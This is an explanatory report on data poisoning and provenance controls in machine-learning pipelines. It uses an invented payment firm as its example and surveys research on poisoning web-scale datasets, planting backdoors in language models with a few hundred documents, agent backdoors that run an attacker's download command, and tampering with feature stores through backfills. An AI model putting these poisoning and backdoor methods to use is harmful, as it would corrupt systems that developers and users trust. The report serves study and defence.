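# Data poisoning and provenance controls in machine-learning training pipelines

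## The parts of a training pipeline and the ways to poison it

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its answers fit the examples. Companies that depend on such models tend to train them repeatedly with a pipeline, a chain of programs that collects data, turns it into inputs, trains a model, logs the result and deploys one version. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Provenance controls record where data and models came from and let someone check that record later.

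The first known poisoning attack, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates to 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for spotting computer worms. Training data is an unusual target because altering it does damage well beyond the machine that stores it. Someone who changes a training file influences the model's decisions, as Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*.

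Poisoning may go unnoticed in a production pipeline because software runs each step and passes the results to the next. The pipeline works on live data whose patterns drift, so the model needs frequent retraining. In a research pipeline, one person runs each script by hand on a fixed dataset and looks at the output.

### One night at an invented payment firm

Suppose a payment firm scores every card payment for fraud and retrains its model each night on 2,000,000 rows. Each row describes one past payment through a few dozen features, which are values the firm computes from raw data and gives to the model as input. The features include the payment amount and the merchant's chargebacks in the last 90 days (payments the bank reversed after cardholders disputed them). Each row also has a label, either fraud or legitimate.

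The rows start as raw records in a data lake, a large general-purpose store. Merchants and cardholders create a record whenever a payment goes through, banks send in chargebacks, and the firm's analysts mark the frauds they confirm. If nobody disputes a payment for some weeks, a script labels it legitimate. The public, including thieves, therefore supplies part of the training set. A validation program checks for missing fields and odd statistics, and the data engineers downstream assume that the records that pass are true.

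Their programs read the records, compute the features and write them to the feature store. The store has an offline part, which keeps the history used for training, and an online part, which keeps the latest values for use when a customer pays. Bitton and colleagues give good reasons for having such a store: teams can reuse one another's features, and the model gets the same values live as it did in training. But reuse also adds risk, because if the firm's credit-limit model also uses the 90-day chargeback count, anyone who can write to that column can influence both models.

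At two in the morning, a scheduler starts the training job, which reads a snapshot of the 2,000,000 rows. The result also depends on the training script, the libraries it imports, and a configuration file that fixes settings such as how fast the weights may change. The firm's machine-learning engineers wrote the script, and strangers wrote most of the libraries. The job saves the finished weights as a file in shared storage. An artifact is any file that a pipeline produces or consumes, including this one.

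While it runs, the job sends its settings, metrics and output files to the experiment tracker, a system that logs them for each run. One metric is the share of known frauds that the new model detects among payments the job kept out of training. An automatic rule compares this figure with last night's, and an engineer may also glance at it. Both checks are reliable only if the job is, because the job computes the figure itself.

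The job then records the model in the model registry, the catalogue of versions. According to the documentation of MLflow, an open-source tool that includes such a registry, each new version under a model's name gets the next number, a link to the run that produced it, and tags, such as one marking it as approved. A program creates a version by giving MLflow the name, a run ID and a source path. The version record in Databricks' *Model Alias* documentation also has a field for the location of the source files. Such an entry points to the weights but doesn't contain them, so someone who can overwrite the file in storage may not need to change the registry.

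Promotion is the decision to move a model version into a more trusted environment, here production. In MLflow, an engineer can promote a version by giving it an alias, a "mutable, named reference" such as *champion*. If someone moves *champion* from version 211 to version 212, the servers that follow the alias switch models, even though no file has changed. At the invented firm, a release script moves the alias whenever the new version's metric is at least as good as the old one's, but the operations team takes the alias as proof that somebody checked the version.

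In the last stage, the serving program looks up *champion*, loads the file at the recorded address, fetches live feature values from the online store and returns a score between 0 and 1. The firm blocks payments that score above 0.9. The payments it lets through become new raw records, and most will reach a later night's training set with the label "legitimate".

### What the attacker may want

The crudest aim is general degradation, which NIST calls availability poisoning because it makes the whole model useless. Someone who flips enough labels in the offline store can produce a fraud model that misses thefts everywhere or blocks large numbers of honest customers. In an early case that NIST describes, researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from ordinary mail, and the filter began to reject ordinary mail. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, also describes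 "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slow to answer. A slow model is nearly useless to a firm that must approve a payment while the customer waits.

A general drop in model performance usually shows up in ordinary metrics. If the share of frauds caught falls from 91% to 70% overnight, the release script keeps the alias pointing to the previous model.

An attacker with a narrower aim wants the model to make specific errors and otherwise work normally. For example, a dishonest merchant may want a fraud model to give low scores to payments to its own shop. False labels on past payments to that shop, or to shops with similar features, can teach the model to treat such payments as legitimate. NIST classifies this as targeted poisoning and calls it notoriously hard to defend against. The attack barely changes the overall metric because one shop accounts for very few of the payments in the test.

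A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a community that publishes security advice, gives the example of a model that passes a fraudulent payment because it is for one specific amount. Suppose the amount is €417.93. The attacker adds fraudulent-looking payments of €417.93 to the training set and labels them legitimate, so the model learns to treat that amount as a sign that a payment is legitimate (the next section covers how few such rows are needed). Tests on normal payments will rarely include that amount. Worse, if some of the poisoned rows end up in the test set, their false labels cause the model's wrong answers to be counted as correct.

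*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that backdoors are more demanding than other poisoning attacks because the attacker needs access to both the training data and the input at prediction time. Access to the input can be hard to get in image recognition, but a thief using a stolen card can control part of a fraud-detection model's input by choosing the transaction amount.

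OWASP uses "targeted" and "backdoor" poisoning interchangeably, *Securing AI Systems* (2025) counts backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, and NIST treats them as separate categories. NIST's distinction is more useful for the fraud model because targeted poisoning affects payments the attacker chose before training, whereas a backdoor works on any payment to which the attacker can later attach the trigger.

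### Poisoned data, a tampered job, a replaced file

Any of these aims can be reached from several places in the pipeline, and the place decides which traces remain.

When data is poisoned, the false rows are mixed in with the rest of the 2,000,000 rows. The engineers' training script is unchanged, the weights file is exactly what that script produced, and every program that ran after the poisoning worked as designed, so an auditor has to find the evidence in the rows.

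An attacker who tampers with the training job can poison the model without changing the stored data. For example, they can add a line to the training script, or to a library it imports, that relabels every €417.93 payment as legitimate in memory just before training starts. The offline store still holds the correct labels, so searching it won't reveal the attack. Attackers can also make subtler changes. NIST cites an attack on dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training. By manipulating the randomness, an attacker can make the model worse on chosen classes.

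An attacker can also replace the model file without touching the data or the training job. They can overwrite the weights in storage after training, or register a different file and move *champion* to it. OWASP groups this with tampering with the job, as manipulation inside the development environment, and puts models that arrive already poisoned from a supplier in a separate class. The invented firm trains from scratch, so it has no such supplier, but its own staff could still tamper with a model. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), whose system *Sentry* checks datasets and models as they load, cite the case of an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

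In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) doubt that an outsider with no account on any of these systems could poison a fraud model. One of them works at the payments company Worldline. They argue that a fraud model's training set is generally not available online, and that even many fraudsters working in parallel could hardly inject enough transactions to matter among the huge number that such systems process each day. They conclude that the pressing danger is evasion, in which fraudsters craft transactions to slip past an already trained model.

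*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) describes a poisoning attack that exploits the retraining of a bank's fraud detector. The attacker has malware on some victims' devices, studies their spending and builds a stand-in for the detector. The attacker lowers the amount of each planned fraud until the stand-in accepts it, then submits the fraud in the victim's name. If the real detector also accepts it, the bank stores it as legitimate and trains on it, and the next fraud can be larger. The attacker controls only the amounts and times of the frauds and never directly changes a label or a computed feature. When the attacker had little or no knowledge of the detector, the bank caught the attack in 55% to 91% of cases, but the thefts still averaged between €41,995 and €388,342, depending on the setting.

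The experiment used real transfers from an Italian bank with synthetic frauds added. It gave the attacker a set of real banking data for building the stand-in, though the researchers admit such data is difficult to obtain. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because volume protects the model as a whole, while Paladini and colleagues' attacker only has to shift the verdict on a handful of victims by changing what looks normal for them. NIST also considers poisoning difficult to mount in practice, but the real cases it lists all involved systems that kept learning from new input after release, as a nightly fraud model does. In those cases, attackers fed bad samples to Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal.

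### Digest, signature, attestation, provenance, reproduction

A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file's bytes. Changing one weight in the fraud model changes the digest, and with a sound hash function it is practically impossible to find two files with the same digest. The training job can compute the digest of the weights file at 03:10, and the serving program can compute it again at 06:00 and load the file only if the two match.

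That comparison needs a trustworthy copy of the first digest, since an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace a digest stored beside it. To protect the digest, the training system signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify the signature, but this proves only that someone holding the private key approved the digest, and that could be an attacker who stole the key.

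An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. An attestation for version 212 might state that the weights came from a specific revision of the training script and a specific snapshot of the 2,000,000 rows, with all three identified by their digests. Gan and Ghodsi describe a common construction in which a signed envelope wraps a statement that lists artifacts and their digests.

Provenance is the wider record of where an artifact came from and what people and programs did to it. For the fraud model, it would cover the raw payment records, the feature programs, the training run, and the moment someone moved *champion*. Attestations can make parts of this record hard to forge later, but they don't ensure that the entries were true when they were made. OWASP lists false or incomplete provenance claims among the limits of the approach.

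Reproduction means running the training again from the recorded data, code and settings and comparing the results. If the second run yields exactly the same bytes, which is called bitwise reproduction, the digests match and the firm knows that the recorded inputs produce this file. A mismatch is harder to interpret. NIST warns that randomness in machine-learning algorithms makes verification more difficult, so two runs may differ even if nobody has tampered with either.

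A digest, and any control that builds on it, can detect only changes made after the digest was taken. Suppose the firm takes a digest of its training snapshot at 02:00. If an attacker puts 200 false labels in the snapshot at 02:03, before the job reads it, the job finds that the digest doesn't match and stops. If the attacker made the change at 01:30, the firm recorded the digest of the poisoned snapshot, so every later check succeeds. A signature on that digest is valid, an attestation that names it is accurate, and a faithful rerun reproduces the same poisoned model. Digests also can't reveal that a tampered job wrote a bad weights file, because the file was already bad when the first digest could be taken.

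Gan and Ghodsi assume that the parties who sign are secure, and defend against tampering after signing. NIST likewise puts cleaning the dataset before protecting it with provenance and integrity attestation.

### Four reasons to trust version 212

When the *champion* alias moves to version 212, the firm's risk officer might ask why anyone should trust the new version. The firm could justify that trust in four ways. It could inspect the training data and the model's behaviour, and rely on a serious search having found nothing wrong. It could restrict who can write to the data, the job, the registry and the alias, so that hardly anyone could have corrupted the version. It could record the version's origin in signed statements, which would show that the approved process made the production file from the approved data. It could also repeat all or part of the training and confirm that an independent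 computation gives the same result.

Most advocates recommend a combination of controls. NIST recommends access controls, data sanitization and validation, and provenance with integrity attestation to counter targeted poisoning. For training autonomous agents, OWASP recommends reproducible pipelines, chain-of-custody records, and adversarial testing before deployment.

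## How much poisoned data an attacker needs and how it gets in

The payment firm gets part of its training data from outsiders. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, depend on outsiders even more. They first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, much of it from strangers' web pages, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples. The danger depends on how much poisoned data an attack needs and how much an outsider can get into the training set.

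### Routes in from outside

Scraped web pages are the route open to the most people. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that such models learn from personal websites and blog posts, so anyone who publishes online may contribute training data. An attacker doesn't have to break into anything, but normally can't tell which pages a developer will collect.

Developers also buy data, and outside contractors often supply the examples for fine-tuning. Attackers could infiltrate these contractors, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of web poisoning (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). A contractor who writes both the question and the answer, or who labels pictures, has an advantage over the owner of a web page, who may control the content but not the label. In an earlier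 experiment that Souly and colleagues cite, 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples taught a language model to treat arbitrary phrases as negative.

Attackers can also insert poisoned data through user feedback and logs. Chatbot developers collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers during later training. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed in 2023 that an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning those preferences. The payment firm's nightly loop has the same weakness, and the attacker in Paladini and colleagues' experiment exploited it at a bank.

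Finally, developers train models on text that other models wrote. Souly and colleagues, for example, collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and refusals from Meta's Llama for their fine-tuning sets. A developer who does the same depends on whoever trained the first model. Attackers can also use a model to write poison in bulk. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write poisoned changelogs, forum answers and manual pages on 10,000 technical topics.

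### Buying a page that the dataset already lists

Researchers assumed in hundreds of papers on poisoning that the attacker could already alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do this without guessing which pages a crawler would pick.

The first way exploits how maintainers publish image datasets. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with a caption for each. Maintainers leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so anyone training on the dataset has to download them from the listed addresses. Some of the web domains in those addresses have since expired. An attacker can register one and put a different image at the old address, and every later download will pair that image with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues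 call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000, for $60 a year. The same amount would have bought control of 0.01% of COYO-700M, a newer and larger dataset. New datasets are also vulnerable, because they take so long to collect that some domains expire before release. When COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

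Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attacker who can change images but not their captions can still poison a model. They looked for images with useful captions on domains for sale within a $1,000 budget, replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained a model that matches images to text. The model put a chosen image in the attacker's preferred category 60% of the time. Attacks intended to make an image filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

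They also checked whether people still downloaded these old lists. They bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and answered every request with an error message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers proposed that maintainers publish a digest of every image, so that the downloading program can discard any file that has changed. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, adopted this. The researchers also added an option to check digests to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. However, three large datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include digests.

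Strict checking also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Website owners resize and re-encode pictures for innocent reasons, which changes the digest just as an attack would. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but attackers can design a poisoned image to match it.

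### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

The second way needs only a few minutes of control over a page. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots, which many developers use for training. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will rarely end up in a snapshot. But an attacker who knows when Wikipedia will copy a given article can edit it just before then, and the false text stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon reverts it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

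At the time of the study, snapshots of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs each copied a block of articles in numerical order, at about the same speed every time. So if a program had copied an article nine hours into the last snapshot, the attacker could expect it to reach that article about nine hours into the next one.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia would copy an article to within an hour on average. About 32% of the reversions in their data took longer than an hour. After allowing for edits made too late to be copied and edits reverted before the copy, they calculated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the maximum 25.3%, partly because Wikipedia copies its smaller editions faster and more predictably.

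Carlini and colleagues calculated these figures without editing Wikipedia. They assumed that Wikipedia wouldn't limit the attacker's editing rate or ban the attacker's IP addresses, though they concede that it probably would. But they also assumed only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could try again.

The paper suggests two changes to how Wikipedia makes its snapshots. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a badly timed malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before release. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of reversions caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

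### 250 documents

Researchers used to state the size of a pretraining attack as a share of the data, such as 0.1%. If an attacker needs a fixed share, larger models are safer because developers train them on more text. A large corpus might hold 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments). An attacker who needs 0.1% of it would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

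Souly and colleagues tested this assumption in October 2025 by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio earlier work had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times.

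Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They chose this aim because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors become measurable only after fine-tuning.

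The researchers measured the attack's effect with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that predicting the next token was, on average, as hard as picking among 50 equally likely ones. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50.

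The attack failed at every size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The perplexity figures below are approximate readings from the curves Anthropic published for the 250-document runs. Anthropic researchers took part in the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
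| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters × 20 tokens per parameter), which makes the poisoned share about 0.00016%. The share was about 22 times as large for the smallest model, yet the attack worked no better on it.

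Producing gibberish may be unusually easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues also tried a subtler backdoor. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint saved halfway through and taught it to switch from English to German after a three-word trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

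A training program reads examples in batches and adjusts the model's weights once per batch. When the researchers packed many poisoned samples into the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that learning it takes a certain number of successive adjustments, but they didn't test this.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The formula they fitted to the results was:

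success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

Here n is the size of the fine-tuning set and p is the number of poisoned examples in it. As p grows, 0.86^p shrinks towards zero, so n has less effect. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit their data as well.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does depend on factors other than dataset size. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned to switch languages, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, at all three dataset sizes tested. A separate test varied the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90. "Near-constant" in the paper's title therefore means constant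 as the dataset grows, with the model, the backdoor and the training settings held fixed.

### What later training does to a backdoor

Training usually continues after the model has processed the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training data, but they had too few runs to explain the pattern.

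Fine-tuning removed far more of the effect. After the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost never worked. About 100 such examples brought the success rate in a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. But these examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted may not have suitable examples. The researchers didn't run these tests on the gibberish models.

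They acknowledge that they hadn't shown that a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training, and that they didn't know whether complicated behaviours need more poisoned documents than simple ones. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside analysis, also argues that producing gibberish is far from stealing data, and that 250 documents may not be enough to plant a complex behaviour in today's largest models.

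In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive later training on clean data. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out a user's requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and executes it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so one backdoor can serve many purposes.

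Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of poisoned document. Some were sample conversations in which the trigger appears and the assistant replies with the malicious command. The others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a software update note saying that a certain folder now requires this command. The prose documents worked better in most settings. They are also harder to filter out because they lack the fixed layout of a chat transcript.

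The trigger mattered even more. One trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might already exist on a computer at Anthropic. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one produced the command. With prose documents and the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With the punctuation marks, it succeeded on only 10.5% even for the largest model. Without a trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

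So a harmful backdoor can survive ordinary fine-tuning, but these attacks used far more poison than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens takes 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, down to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, and the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time. That amount is close to Souly and colleagues', but the result comes from single runs.

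The study doesn't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. All three models trained on 100 billion tokens, so changing the share also changed the number. Attacks also differ in this respect. The success of Phantom Transfer, which a later section describes, depends on the share.

### How general quality falls with the share of poison

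An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to calculate the amount of poisoned data needed differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with different shares of poisoned tokens. For each poisoned model, they trained another on clean data with the same design, number of tokens and schedule. They then measured the perplexity of both on ordinary text that neither had seen. A lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better.

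They write the poisoned share of tokens as ε and define the loss of quality as:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of its clean twin) − 1

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05, a loss of 5%. The measurements roughly followed a power law:

Δ(ε) ≈ C × ε^a

C sets the overall level of damage, and the exponent a determines how fast the damage grows with the poisoned share. Doubling that share multiplies the damage by 2^a, so the damage doubles if a is 1 and quadruples if a is 2. In the experiments, a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and the stage of training.

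Halder and colleagues found this odd because simple theory predicts an exponent of exactly 2. Training moves a model's weights towards a point where its error is lowest, and a small share of poison shifts that point by a distance proportional to ε. If the error varies smoothly, it increases with the square of the distance near its lowest point, so the damage should be proportional to ε². A fractional exponent means that one of these assumptions is wrong.

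Their explanation starts from rare examples that carry a lot of information. They built a simplified mathematical model in which a clean example's strength exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. The learning rule caps the influence of any single example. A higher cap preserves more of the information in rare clean examples but lets each poisoned example do more damage. The best cap depends on the amount of poisoned data, and this dependence produces the fractional exponent.

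The exponent also depends on the amount of clean data per parameter. When clean data is scarce, a single poisoned example can overwhelm the few clean ones for the same parameter, and the exponent is q/(q+2). When clean data is plentiful, it dilutes the poison everywhere, and the exponent is 2 − 2/q. With q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a tenth when clean data is scarce and to a hundredth when it is plentiful.

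Simulations of the simplified model confirmed both exponents. The link to real language models is weaker because it rests on assumptions about training that Halder and colleagues present as a hypothesis. They also say the behaviour at very small shares needs more experiments.

The power law is consistent with the 250-document result because the two measure different things. Halder and colleagues also put a trigger in their poisoned documents, but they tested the models on clean text without it. Their Δ therefore measures average quality, which a backdoor is meant to leave unchanged. Souly and colleagues found no significant loss of ability when they ran a backdoored Pythia on standard benchmarks.

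The difference probably arises because clean documents almost never contain the trigger. Adding more clean documents improves the model's general ability and so reduces general damage, but it teaches the model little about what to do after the trigger. An attacker who wants to degrade a model must therefore add more poison as the corpus grows, while one who wants a simple backdoor may not have to.

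This limits Lunghi and colleagues' argument that the volume of payments protects a fraud model. Volume may help much less against a backdoor triggered by payments of €417.93. 250 poisoned rows would make up only 0.0125% of the nightly set of 2,000,000 rows.

Even so, 250 rows might not be enough to poison a fraud model, because learning from rows with a few dozen features is a very different task from learning from documents of 1,680 tokens. Some customers and thieves will also happen to make payments of €417.93, and their correctly labelled rows would weaken the effect of the false ones. The firm would have to test its own model to find out how many rows an attacker would need.

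### Demonstrations and attacks in use

In all of these experiments, researchers poisoned models that they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. The experiments show that an attack can work once the poison is in the training set, but Anthropic considers getting it there the main obstacle for attackers. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page, it points out, could just make the page longer. The routes that Carlini and colleagues found would supply more than enough poison. Souly and colleagues calculate that poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset, which is well over a thousand times the poisoned share in their largest run.

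Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain attack by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In the 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, only one domain with more than ten images met both conditions, and it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image by August 2022, too many to check by hand, so they examined a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

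That search covered one attack method on two datasets and is now four years old. The real cases that NIST lists all came through user input, so they match the payment firm's situation more closely than the web-scale experiments do.

A lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has poisoned a language model, because a good backdoor leaves ordinary test results unchanged. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

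## Feature stores as a place to alter training data

Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits let an outsider influence what a developer collects. Someone with write access to a feature store can alter data after it has been collected and validated, including values that the developer computed itself. That person may be an employee or an intruder who has taken over an employee's or a program's account.

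### How a payment becomes a training row

*Managed Geo-Distributed Feature Store* (Li, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of a feature store for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had not yet built some parts of the store. An engineer defines a set of features by naming a source table and supplying a transformation, the code that turns source rows into feature values. The store runs that code on a schedule and saves the results.

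Each saved record has an ID, the feature values and two timestamps. The event timestamp is the time the values apply to, and the creation timestamp is the time the store saved them. The offline store keeps every record, and the online store keeps only the record with the latest event timestamp for each ID.

At the payment firm, the transformation counts each merchant's chargebacks over the previous 90 days as of 23:59, and the store saves the count at 00:40. For merchant 5127, the offline store might contain these records, among others:

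| Event timestamp | Creation timestamp | Chargebacks in last 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June, 23:59 | 15 June, 00:40 | 3 |
| 15 June, 23:59 | 16 June, 00:40 | 4 |
| 16 June, 23:59 | 17 June, 00:40 | 6 |
| 31 August, 23:59 | 1 September, 00:40 | 31 |

On 16 June at 15:20, a customer pays this merchant €84. The cardholder disputes the payment in August, so the firm labels it fraud. At 02:00 on 1 September, the training job needs a row for the payment.

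The row shouldn't contain the latest count of 31, because that includes chargebacks from after 16 June and one from this payment. Training on such values, which engineers call data leakage, produces a model that does well in tests but badly on live payments, because it has learned from information that nobody has when the customer pays.

A point-in-time join prevents this. For each training row, it takes the latest value with an event timestamp at or before the row's own, as described in *Feature retrieval*, part of the manual for Feast, a popular open-source feature store. For the payment at 15:20 on 16 June, that value is the count of 4 from 15 June.

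The value the rule selects can still differ from the one the live model used. For a payment at 00:10 on 17 June, the rule selects the count of 6 because its event timestamp is 23:59. But the store didn't save that count until 00:40, so the live model scored the payment with a count of 4. Li and colleagues' design therefore also allows for the expected delay. Training and serving values may differ for other reasons, such as separate programs computing them or source records arriving late. Engineers call any such difference training-serving skew.

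The join's reliance on event timestamps is a weakness that matters more here. In SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, whoever writes a record supplies its timestamp, according to AWS's *Feature Store concepts*. Someone can write a record in September, date it 15 June, and so change what the firm appears to have known in June.

### Five places to make the change

An attacker might delete most of a merchant's disputes from the raw chargeback table, upstream of both stores. This lowers the merchant's dispute count in both stores and removes fraud labels, because the firm takes those from the same disputes. The deletion affects every model that uses the count or the labels. The only traces are in the table's change history, if it has one, and in the records of the banks that sent the disputes.

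An upstream attacker is limited to feature values that false raw records can produce. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) describes the same problem for malware detectors, where changing feature values directly often gives a combination that no working program could have. In the payment data, no set of chargebacks can produce a 90-day count lower than the 30-day count. An attacker who writes straight to the feature store might create such a row by mistake, so the firm can test for rows like this.

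One condition added to the transformation code could make it skip chargebacks for a whole category of shops. From then on, the offline and online stores would receive the same wrong values, and so would every model that reads the feature. Older values would stay correct until someone recomputed them.

A change to a feature's code can be traced by comparing the old and new versions, provided the store keeps both. In Li and colleagues' design, changing the code requires a new version number. Feast added experimental versioning in March 2026 because teams had trouble finding out who had changed a definition and when.

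A backfill is a job that recomputes past values. Engineers need backfills when a new feature has no history or a repaired feature's past values are wrong. In Li and colleagues' design, a user can start one at any time for a chosen range of dates.

Suppose a dishonest engineer runs a backfill with altered code on 3 September. The backfill saves a new record for merchant 5127 with an event timestamp of 15 June, 23:59, and a chargeback count of 0. The offline store now has two records for the merchant with that timestamp. According to an older Feast manual page, *Getting training features*, the record with the newer creation timestamp takes precedence. The row for the €84 payment therefore changes from 4 chargebacks to 0. The online store ignores the new record because it already has a later one, so live scoring shows nothing unusual.

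Every model later trained on those dates is affected. Both records remain, and a creation timestamp almost three months after the event is easy to find. But a legitimate backfill leaves the same pattern, and Feast makes the creation timestamp optional.

A backfill can also change many training rows with few writes. Suppose the attacker raises the past counts of 50 honest merchants, hoping the model will learn that a high count is harmless. This means changing 4,500 daily records over 90 days. If each merchant has 20 payments a day in the training set, those changes alter the count in 90,000 rows, or 4.5% of the 2,000,000, without changing any labels.

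An attacker can alter training data by writing directly to a feature store's offline store. SageMaker keeps offline data as files in a storage bucket in the customer's own account, as AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Feature Store offline store data format* explains. Towards Data Science's tutorial *Ingesting Historical Feature Data into SageMaker Feature Store* shows how to add historical data by uploading files to the bucket without using the store's own interface. An attacker with the same access can write any value for any date without changing the transformation code. This affects models that train on those files but doesn't change live values.

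When a record arrives through the service, SageMaker adds columns showing when it received the request and when it wrote the data. If someone uploads a file directly to the bucket instead, those columns contain whatever the uploader put there. The firm then has to rely on the bucket's access log, if it keeps one, or recompute the values from the raw records and look for differences.

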